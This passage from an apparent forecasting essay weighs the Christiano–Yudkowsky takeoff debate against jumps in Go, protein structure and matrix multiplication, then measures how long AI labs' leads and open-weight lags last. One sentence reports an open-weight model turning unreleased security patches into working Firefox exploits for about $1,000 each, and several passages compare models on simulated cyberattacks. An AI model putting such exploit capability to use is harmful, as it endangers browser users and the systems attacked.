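Setting a, b and c to 1 gives 9/4. Amanov and colleagues also proved that no combination of these ingredients gives a better result.

The theory that connects the steps is Strassen's own work from the 1980s, so specialists had known it for almost forty years. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, examined 38 of the 372 groups of results in OpenAI's October release to separate new techniques from established ones, and found that one recurring pattern was applying known methods in new settings. This counts against the idea that the problem needed more ordinary research funding, since a specialist with the right idea could have found the October proof decades earlier.

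The November proof that 9/4 is the limit is much longer. According to Maier, it assumes that some method does better, then repeatedly uses that method to shrink a kind of network that tests whether the words in a list are all different. This leads to a contradiction, because companion papers prove that such networks can't be smaller than a certain size.

#### What it cost, and who could repeat it

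OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports that each result took, on average, about as much computing as ChatGPT Pro uses in three hours of thinking, and that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. Even if every failed attempt cost as much, the whole exercise would have cost between $400,000 and $4 million, far less than the generous estimate for human work on this one problem. OpenAI's earlier work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids, had by itself cost millions of dollars in computing, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

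These figures leave out the far larger cost of developing the model, which OpenAI would have spent anyway for reasons unrelated to matrices. In September 2026, a forecaster listing the inputs to research on the exponent would have found a few professors and their students.

Mathematicians absorbed the October result within weeks. By 22 October, Amanov and colleagues had a version of the proof for every number system in which one can divide. Shpilka (2026) followed five days later with *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. OpenAI had proved that a fast method exists but had not constructed one. Shpilka's paper gives an explicit algorithm, and so does *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026), whose algorithm uses only whole-number arithmetic. On 9 November, Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026) published a simpler proof that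 avoids part of Strassen's theory, in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*.

But understanding a published proof is much easier than finding one. To match OpenAI the way Facebook matched AlphaGo Zero, another lab would need a model that can solve problems this hard. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) had noted in September that Anthropic and Google were also reporting advances in mathematics, so OpenAI was probably not far ahead in general ability.

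#### Whether Christiano should have been surprised

Under Christiano's first premise, giant jumps are surprising only where many people have been making slow, steady progress. Progress on this problem was certainly slow and steady, but it is less clear that many people were working on it. The problem had been famous for more than fifty years, and solving it would have made someone's career, yet there were only nine record-setters in 37 years, which is few for a crowded field.

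His second premise explains why the field was small. The exponent describes matrices so large that no computer will ever multiply them, and Maier expects no change in practical computing. Companies that care about the real speed of matrix multiplication spend their billions on chips. So the result does not refute Christiano. It does refute a simpler rule that people often take from him, that a long smooth record is itself a reason to expect small steps, because the result could not have been predicted from the thirty-seven years of tiny gains before it.

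### What the three cases have in common

| | Go | Protein structure | Matrix multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others working on it | A handful of small teams | Dozens of academic groups | About nine record-setters since 1987 |
| Winner's effort | About 20 people | About 10 people, later about 30 | Mostly one prompt to one agent per paper |
| Size of the jump | About 10 years | At least 5 years | 2.5 to nearly 1,100 years of progress, made in about two |
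| Time until others came close | About a year | Less than 8 months | About 3 weeks, from the published proof |

In all three cases, the winner brought methods and computing power from a much larger field. AlphaGo's networks came from image recognition, part of AlphaFold 2's design came from language modelling, and a general-purpose model solved the matrix problem. Spending within the small field could not have predicted these advances, because the decisive spending took place outside it.

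Earlier work in the larger field gave warning of all three jumps. In December 2014, ten months before AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, two groups published neural networks that could often predict an expert's next move in Go. Academic work on deep networks for protein structure appeared about two years before AlphaFold's first contest. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026, weeks before the matrix result. As with the first fast crossing of the Atlantic by air, the existing record contained no sign of the jump, but a neighbouring technology did. The warnings gave little indication of the date or size of the jumps, though, and people had perhaps one to two years to act on the first two and almost no time for the third.

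Concentrated engineering mattered in Go and protein structure, where one large team built one system while its competitors worked alone, in pairs, or in separate laboratories. It explains less about matrix multiplication, because OpenAI's engineers had concentrated on the model, and applying it to the exponent took almost no extra work. This may be the more important precedent, since a lab with such a model can enter thousands of small fields in a month, though most of these attempts fail. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI reported full solutions to 63 percent of the 372 problems on which it published results, which is about 6 percent of the 4,000 it tried.

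An outsider also needs a way to tell whether its methods are working. Go has a final score, CASP compares predicted protein structures with experimental ones, and a proof checker can test a proof. DeepMind and OpenAI could therefore try many approaches without first learning to judge work as a specialist would. In fields such as drug development, the decisive test takes years and involves patients, so a lab with better methods would still have to wait for the results.

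Both labs also kept their work private until it was finished. DeepMind kept the victory over Fan Hui secret for three months, and nobody outside the company could see AlphaFold 2 improve between the contests of 2018 and 2020. In 2021 Christiano thought surprises from big private projects were becoming rarer. The mathematical results of 2026 are evidence against that. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes them to an internal model, which outsiders still couldn't use when the papers appeared. An advisory group of mathematicians had asked AI labs to stop testing hard problems on such models, warning of "a two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field". OpenAI declined, saying it needed to keep evaluating its models on mathematics and other sciences.

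Progress in Go sped up sharply even for people inside DeepMind, so secrecy, which can make steady work look like a jump, doesn't explain most of it. DeepMind rated the version that beat Fan Hui at 3,144, the one that beat Lee at 3,739, a version from January 2017 at 4,858 and AlphaGo Zero at 5,185. That is a gain of about 2,000 points in two years, five times the earlier pace. Insiders would have seen several large steps, while the public saw fewer and larger ones.

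### Redrawing the boundary of a field

Each of these jumps looks unsurprising if we describe the field narrowly enough. In 2021, Vanessa Kosoy objected to explaining jumps this way. Suppose a small group creates transformative AI with some new Technology X. A defender of Christiano could say that AI was crowded but Technology X was not, so Christiano's view allowed for the jump. She raised the same problem about startups that succeed where large companies fail. If we decide afterward that each successful startup was alone in its field, no startup's success can count as evidence against Christiano's view.

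How surprising the matrix result looks depends on how the field is defined. If the field is research on the exponent, it was nearly empty, and the jump was an ordinary event in a neglected area. But if the field includes everyone whose tools could be applied to the exponent, OpenAI was part of it and it was among the best-funded in the world, which makes the result a giant jump in a crowded field.

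One participant replied that progress should be less smooth in narrow fields than in broad ones. Suppose a broad field consists of a hundred equally important narrow ones, and performance in one of them doubles overnight. That narrow field has improved by 100 percent, but the average for the broad field has risen by only 1 percent. On this reading, the theory makes a different prediction for each way of defining a field, so it doesn't need a single correct boundary. Kosoy said this made a lot of sense.

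She then asked how much weight each narrow field should get. If the one that doubled accounts for half of what people care about, the broad average rises by 50 percent. The Manhattan Project might be a small step for military technology averaged over all its branches, but its own branch had an outsized effect. Kosoy thought the importance of advances is heavy-tailed, so even a correctly weighted average would still be somewhat jumpy.

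We can test this reply on the three cases by using a broader measure that people cared about before the results came out. The matrix result made no computer faster. AlphaGo made DeepMind famous and drew attention to AI, but by itself it did little for what AI could do outside games. Neither jump appears on the broader measure, as we would expect if the reply is right.

AlphaFold's jump also appears on a broader measure, the number of proteins whose structure is known. The US government had spent close to a billion dollars on a programme to determine structures in bulk. By July 2022 experimenters had deposited about 190,000 structures and were adding roughly 14,000 a year. DeepMind and its partners then published predictions for more than 200 million proteins and rated about 35 percent of them highly accurate. At their existing rate, experimenters would have needed more than 5,000 years to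 produce as many structures as there were highly accurate predictions. A prediction is worth less than an experiment, and many of the proteins are close relatives of each other, but the jump remains after any reasonable discount for both. The record looks smooth again only on a still broader measure, such as the number of new drugs approved each year.

Protein structure is therefore the most troublesome of the three cases for Christiano. Dozens of teams had worked on one measure, agreed on in advance, that mattered to a rich industry. His best defence is that few of those teams had substantial resources. That is true, but he would then have to concede that a valuable problem went decades without attracting well-funded attempts.

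In the discussion of startups, another participant suggested a more useful test, which was to look at the returns of all startups together, including the failures. If they earned 100 percent while the rest of the economy earned 5, something would be wrong with the theory. If they earned 10 percent, the successes would just be the lucky outcomes of risky investments. Kosoy replied that this confuses expected progress with actual progress. Expected progress can follow a smooth curve even when actual progress does not, and he argued that society will care about actual progress because it has to live through it.

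Christiano defined the field by the task instead of the technology. He said he would be surprised if an uncrowded technology rapidly overtook the state of the art on a task people care about a lot, even a task as broad as making money. He added that this happens sometimes but accounts for a minority of progress. Under this definition, nobody can defend the theory by declaring Technology X a separate field. AlphaFold should therefore count as at least a moderate surprise, and enough such surprises could in principle disprove the theory.

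The three jumps had the same cause, and it gives Christiano some support when it comes to AI itself. DeepMind and OpenAI won by bringing the resources of a large field into a small one. A newcomer can't easily beat the leading AI labs this way, because there is no larger and richer field of computing to bring better methods from. The newcomer would have to find the new idea and the resources separately.

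Kosoy saw two reasons this might protect the leaders less than it seems to. Turning an idea into a working product takes less work in software than in most industries, because processors and operating systems already handle so many of the details. Dangerous AI might take even less, since it would not need a polished interface or a sales department. The October proof is a small example of the first reason, as it set a record using ideas from the 1980s and perhaps a few hundred dollars of computing.

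Kosoy ultimately objected to Christiano's confidence, but he claimed less of it than his critics sometimes assume. He put the chance of a fast takeoff at roughly 30 percent, and gave the more extreme kind of world that Yudkowsky describes a 10 to 20 percent chance. He asked Kosoy whether that was really a high level of confidence, given how many other strange futures he also had to assign some probability to.

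## How long a lead lasts among AI labs

Several companies now spend far more on general-purpose AI models than anyone spent on Go or protein structure. Their leads over one another are usually short, though how short depends on the test and the dates one counts from.

### From o1 to R1

OpenAI released an early version of o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024 and the full version on 5 December. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025, along with a paper on how it trained the model. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students, DeepSeek reported scores of 79.8 percent for R1 and 79.2 percent for o1. The two models also scored nearly the same on programming contests.

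OpenAI's lead on that exam lasted 46 days, counting from the release of the full o1. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports a lead of 130 days, based on an index that combines many tests. That count starts on 12 September, when OpenAI released an early version of o1. R1 was no better than that version on the index, but it was far better on the exam, where the early version had scored only about 45 percent.

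### OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and it set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index. On 17 November Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it, so by that measure the lead lasted about a week. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October, when the best models scored 169, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. At 14 points a year, that gap is about two and a half months of progress.

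Epoch AI also tests models on work its own staff do, such as designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65 percent of the available marks in October. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found the two companies 17 points apart, with Fable 5.2 at 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra still at 65.

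Some of that gap may be luck. The October round had 11 tasks and gave each model one attempt at each, so each task was worth about nine points. If the November round was a similar size, the gap is less than two tasks. There is also a good reason for the two measures to differ. Most benchmarks have answers that are easy to check, and Epoch AI's staff found that models did worst on open-ended work that needed judgement.

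OpenAI led on other tests. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, but found it bad at software engineering. The model before it had the same weakness. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) put GPT-6 Astra two points ahead of Fable 5.1 overall but three points behind it on software. Which lab is ahead can therefore depend on whether a company needs a model to write code or to review contracts.

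### How far behind open-weight models are

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag in 2026 range from two to ten months, even though this lag should be easier to measure because the weights' release dates are public.

| Test | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release, 3 months by 3 December |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Average since January, as of May | 4 months |
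| METR's time horizons | Fitted trend | 4.4 months |
| Short cybersecurity tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Long simulated cyberattacks | GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 months |
| Epoch AI's cybersecurity index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Nine public benchmarks | Several | 4 to 6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | Several | 8 to 10 months |

Raschka measures an open model's lag by counting back from the day its weights became public to the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as well. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337 on an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Its weights came out on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, only because another 29 days had passed.

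A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, then drops. Suppose such a model comes out every 120 days and is always 64 days behind on arrival. The lag will range from 64 to 184 days and average 124, or about four months. Two analysts looking at the same models could report lags of two months and six months because they measured on different dates.

The date of measurement explains part of the difference between the overall lag and the lag in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* describes the position in mid-October, before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were released. The best open-weight model was then GLM-5.3, which scored 160. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March and GPT-5.5 had scored 162 in April, so GLM-5.3 was level with closed models from six or seven months earlier. But GLM-5.3 was released in August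 (Lambert, 2026, *Open Language Models*), when it was only four or five months behind.

The measured lag also depends on the length of the tasks. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models on 70 short tasks, each testing one hacking skill, and on simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier, but on the long attacks it got only as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. A longer lag on long attacks is to be expected, because small differences in reliability at each step add up. However, AISI had fewer simulated networks than short tasks and considers that result weaker evidence.

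Developers can also choose to lag. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent.

The largest estimates of how far open models lag come from private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see. *How far behind are open models?* compares about 110 results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag roughly twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones. The most likely reason is that some open-weight developers train on public test questions or very similar material. If so, private benchmarks better predict how a model will do on new problems, and the usual figure of three or four months understates the lag.

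Studies disagree even on whether the gap has widened or narrowed since early 2025. In the same study, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses another Artificial Analysis index, the gap peaked at nearly ten months in December 2024 and has since shrunk to between two and three and a half months. That peak coincides with the release of DeepSeek V3, which the index matched with a closed model from March 2024. The research firm SemiAnalysis judged V3 about equal to GPT-4o, released in May 2024, which would make the lag seven months.

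#### When a lag shrinks without anyone catching up

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) calculates how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones from their time horizons, the length of tasks they can handle. The best closed models' horizons were 1.74 times as long as those of the best open-weight models. Closed models' horizons were doubling every 5.5 months, so that ratio equals a lag of log₂(1.74) × 5.5 ≈ 4.4 months. METR later estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months for public models in general. At that pace, the lag would be only 2.9 months, even though the gap in capability would be the same.

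When progress is fast, a lag in months understates how much more capable the leader is. In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average gap for open-weight models at about 7 points and three months. In May 2026 it put the gap at 8 points and four months, so open-weight models had, if anything, slipped a little by both measures.

### What helps followers catch up

Published methods are the most obvious help to labs trying to catch up. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, partly to protect its lead, but it announced that it had trained the model by reinforcement learning and that results improved with more of this training. From that, other labs could tell that the approach was worth a large investment. DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model within ten weeks, which suggests that it was already working along similar lines. DeepSeek then published much more about its method than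 OpenAI had, and anyone could build on it.

Researchers who change employers take with them knowledge that never appears in papers, including which approaches failed. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. In the summer of 2025 Meta, which had fallen behind, hired a group of senior researchers from OpenAI and other rivals. By April 2026 its Muse Spark model scored 155 on Epoch AI's index, against 158 for OpenAI's strongest model at the time. Meta was also spending enormous sums on computing, so the new staff don't account for all of its improvement.

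A follower can also train on a stronger model's outputs, a technique called distillation. In DeepSeek's paper on R1, large-scale reinforcement learning brought a model with 32 billion parameters to 47 percent on the mathematics exam. Training a model of the same size on answers written by R1 cost less and brought it to about 73 percent. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. To the extent that followers rely on distillation, their attempts are not independent, and a follower that only imitates will have trouble taking the lead.

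Similar computing budgets keep the richest labs close together, but they don't explain how the open-weight developers keep up. By Epoch AI's estimates, some of them speculative, training GPT-5 took about 11 times as much computing as training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which came out less than six months later and scored only two points lower. xAI's Grok 4 took more than seven times as much computing as GPT-5 and scored lower than both. Amazon plans to spend more on buildings and equipment in 2026 than any other company, yet when it released the weights of its Ergo model in December, Ergo was 175 days behind the closed models and well behind Moonshot's.

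### What makes leads last

US export controls are meant to lengthen the American lead over China. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Chinese labs have partly compensated by renting chips in other countries. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply a lot of computing to Chinese companies. The Business Times reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to these chips. If Moonshot were the only open-weight developer, six more months between releases would add about three months to the average lag. Releases from other developers would reduce that effect, though many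 of those developers are also Chinese.

Having many users may become an advantage in itself. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from people using their models. A lab that gives away its weights doesn't see most of what people do with them.

AI that speeds up its owner's research could have the largest effect. METR found that Anthropic's pace had doubled, which raises the possibility that a lead helps a lab pull further ahead. Suppose two labs are both improving by 14 points a year and one is 7 points, or six months, ahead. If the leader's pace doubles and the follower's doesn't, the gap after a year will be 21 points. The leader will have passed the follower's level only nine months earlier, but the follower will need another 18 months to reach the leader's.

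Nearly all published estimates of the lag between labs are retrospective. There is little sign so far that the leading labs are diverging, since OpenAI's newest model tied Anthropic's within about a week. Either OpenAI has also sped up, or whatever made Anthropic faster spreads easily between labs.

### Leads the public can't see

Raschka warns that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models. On the day OpenAI released the early version of o1, it published a score of about 74 percent on the mathematics exam for a version it had not released. R1 scored far higher than the public version, but OpenAI had been close to R1's level for at least 130 days when R1 came out.

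OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, is a clearer case. OpenAI announced it on 20 December 2024 and released it, somewhat changed, on 16 April 2025. An open-weight model from Alibaba came within 1.5 points of it on Epoch AI's index that July, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in either score. This was three months after o3's release but seven months after the announcement, and OpenAI must have had the model for a while before announcing it. (Anyone who insists on a higher score has to wait until January 2026, when Kimi K2.5 beat o3 by a point.)

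Some models are never released to the public. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Tests of Fable will therefore miss some of what the model can do in cybersecurity and biology, where governments most want to know the lag.

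Followers also delay releasing models, so public lags don't always understate private ones. If a closed lab waits four months before releasing a model and an open-weight lab waits one, the private lag is three months longer than the public one. If both wait four months, the two lags are equal. Closed labs probably wait longer, because they test more and have less need to attract attention, but outsiders don't have the dates to confirm this.

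### Borrowing a large lab's investment

A small team with access to a private model can get ahead of a field that has worked on a problem for years. In early November 2026, a startup called Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which had been open since 2008. Linford (2026), in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, reports that the startup's research system ran on an unreleased Anthropic model and had the proof by the third day.

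The conjecture concerns how many bits of its input a computer has to read to answer a yes-or-no question. If a quantum computer reads the input T times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the input bits, of degree at most 2T. A bit's influence is the average squared change in that probability when the bit flips. Under the conjecture, if a polynomial of degree d stays between 0 and 1 and has variance ε, at least one bit has an influence of at least (ε/d)^c, where c is a constant that doesn't depend on the number of bits.

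An ordinary computer can exploit this by reading the most influential bit, substituting its value into the polynomial, and repeating the process on what remains. Each reading uses up some of a limited total influence, so the variance soon becomes small and the computer can answer with the average. The number of readings grows as a fixed power of T instead of exponentially. For yes-or-no questions about random inputs, a quantum computer therefore can't need exponentially fewer readings than an ordinary one on most inputs. This doesn't affect methods that depend on special structure in the input, such as the quantum algorithm for factoring large numbers.

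Lean has verified the proof, and Scott Aaronson, one of the two people who posed the conjecture, wrote in November 2026 that human experts had gone through it and understood it.

As with OpenAI's matrix result, the expensive part was a model that a large lab had built for other uses. OpenAI ran its own model, but here an outside team supplied the research system and chose the problem, so many more people can make such an attempt than can train a leading model.

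They need the lab's permission, so they are less independent than they look. A lab could refuse access or take up the best problems itself. Open-weight models remove the need for permission some months later. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 worked backwards from security patches that had not yet reached users and built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each.

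### Whether transformative AI will come from the mainstream

Yudkowsky thinks transformative AI may come from an area where few people have worked. Christiano expects it to come from the mainstream, and in 2021 he agreed that something like this assumption was "load-bearing" for his view. He meant that more people would be working on the decisive method than were working on language models in 2021, not that it must already be the most profitable way to do anything. He argued that a method within a factor of four of the best on tasks people care about would already excite many investors, who would fund it on the chance that it might win.

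Yudkowsky thought this needed more premises than Christiano had given. In the discussion that Christiano and colleagues published, Yudkowsky listed three: the work takes $100 billion, several parties will invest $10 billion first, and the first $10 billion already brings large benefits because there are no big thresholds. He also thought that core research teams often don't scale well past about 50 people.

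The second premise has come true many times over. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) reports that Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total is up to $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025, though some of that is for things like warehouses. By late October, these four companies and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending, including leases of up to 30 years, according to a Bloomberg count reported by The Next Web. The third premise has held up so far, since each round of spending has produced models that people pay for, but it is still unknown whether the first is true.

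Rob Bensinger doubted that any argument from efficient markets or past inventions could show that a surprise from a niche is very unlikely. He argued that the power of the first AGI will depend on how intelligence works, not on how much impact earlier inventions had. He compared the appeal to base rates to standing in a bookshop and worrying that most shops don't sell books. He would accept the conclusion from someone who had a detailed account of how current methods lead to AGI, but the support would then come from that account rather than from markets or past inventions.

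Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, defended relying on the base rate. If new discoveries hardly ever have an immediate large impact in dozens of other fields, there is probably a reason, even if nobody knows it. He would start from about 5 percent and raise that if AGI turned out to rest on something as new as nuclear physics was in 1945, but he saw no sign that it did. His argument is the better one as long as AI keeps improving by methods like the present ones, and five years of further progress by mostly the same methods have strengthened it. It does not account for a method that nobody has thought of yet.

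Christiano's threshold is also low by today's standards. In 2021 he put language modelling three to four orders of magnitude below semiconductors. Chip companies sold about $556 billion of chips that year, so he meant roughly $56 million to $560 million. Safe Superintelligence, which a former chief scientist of OpenAI co-founded, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without releasing a product. If a company like that overtook everyone with a secret method, Christiano could call it mainstream because of the money, and Yudkowsky could call it a corner because hardly anyone else was trying the method. They would have to agree beforehand on whether to count dollars, people or rival teams.

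### What each side should expect next

If Christiano is right, a few rich labs should keep the top scores on broad indexes, and rivals should match each new model within months. A replacement for today's methods should start out worse and attract heavy investment while it catches up. A big success from an area with few researchers would count against his view. In 2021, for example, he said he would be really surprised if the EfficientZero paper turned out to be crucial for making robots work.

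Yudkowsky can expect nearly all of this too. He has said that he sees the future as mostly unpredictable, with rare exceptions, and he has never said that small steps would stop before the decisive one. But he should expect more often than Christiano does that a method with few people behind it will suddenly beat well-funded rivals at something valuable. Christiano asked him why, if transformative AI had an even chance of coming from such a method, the chance would be less than 10 percent for machine translation. General-purpose models from large labs have since become some of the best at translation, much as Christiano guessed, though Google has had competition.

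One test of their views would be whether a company outside the largest spenders beats the record on Epoch AI's index by 14 points, a year's progress at the earlier pace, with a method its rivals had ignored. Suppose Yudkowsky gave this a 10 percent chance each year and Christiano 2 percent. Under the scoring they used for the Mathematical Olympiad, Yudkowsky would gain 2.3 bits if it happened, and Christiano would gain about an eighth of a bit for each year it didn't. Christiano would need about 19 years without such an event to offset Yudkowsky's gain from one.

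A lab could also pull far ahead while doing the same kind of work as everyone else, if its AI sped up its research and its rivals' AI did not speed up theirs. Christiano would then be right about where transformative AI came from, but governments would still have to deal with a single dominant lab. The warning sign would be a gap in points that widens over several releases while the lag in months hardly changes.
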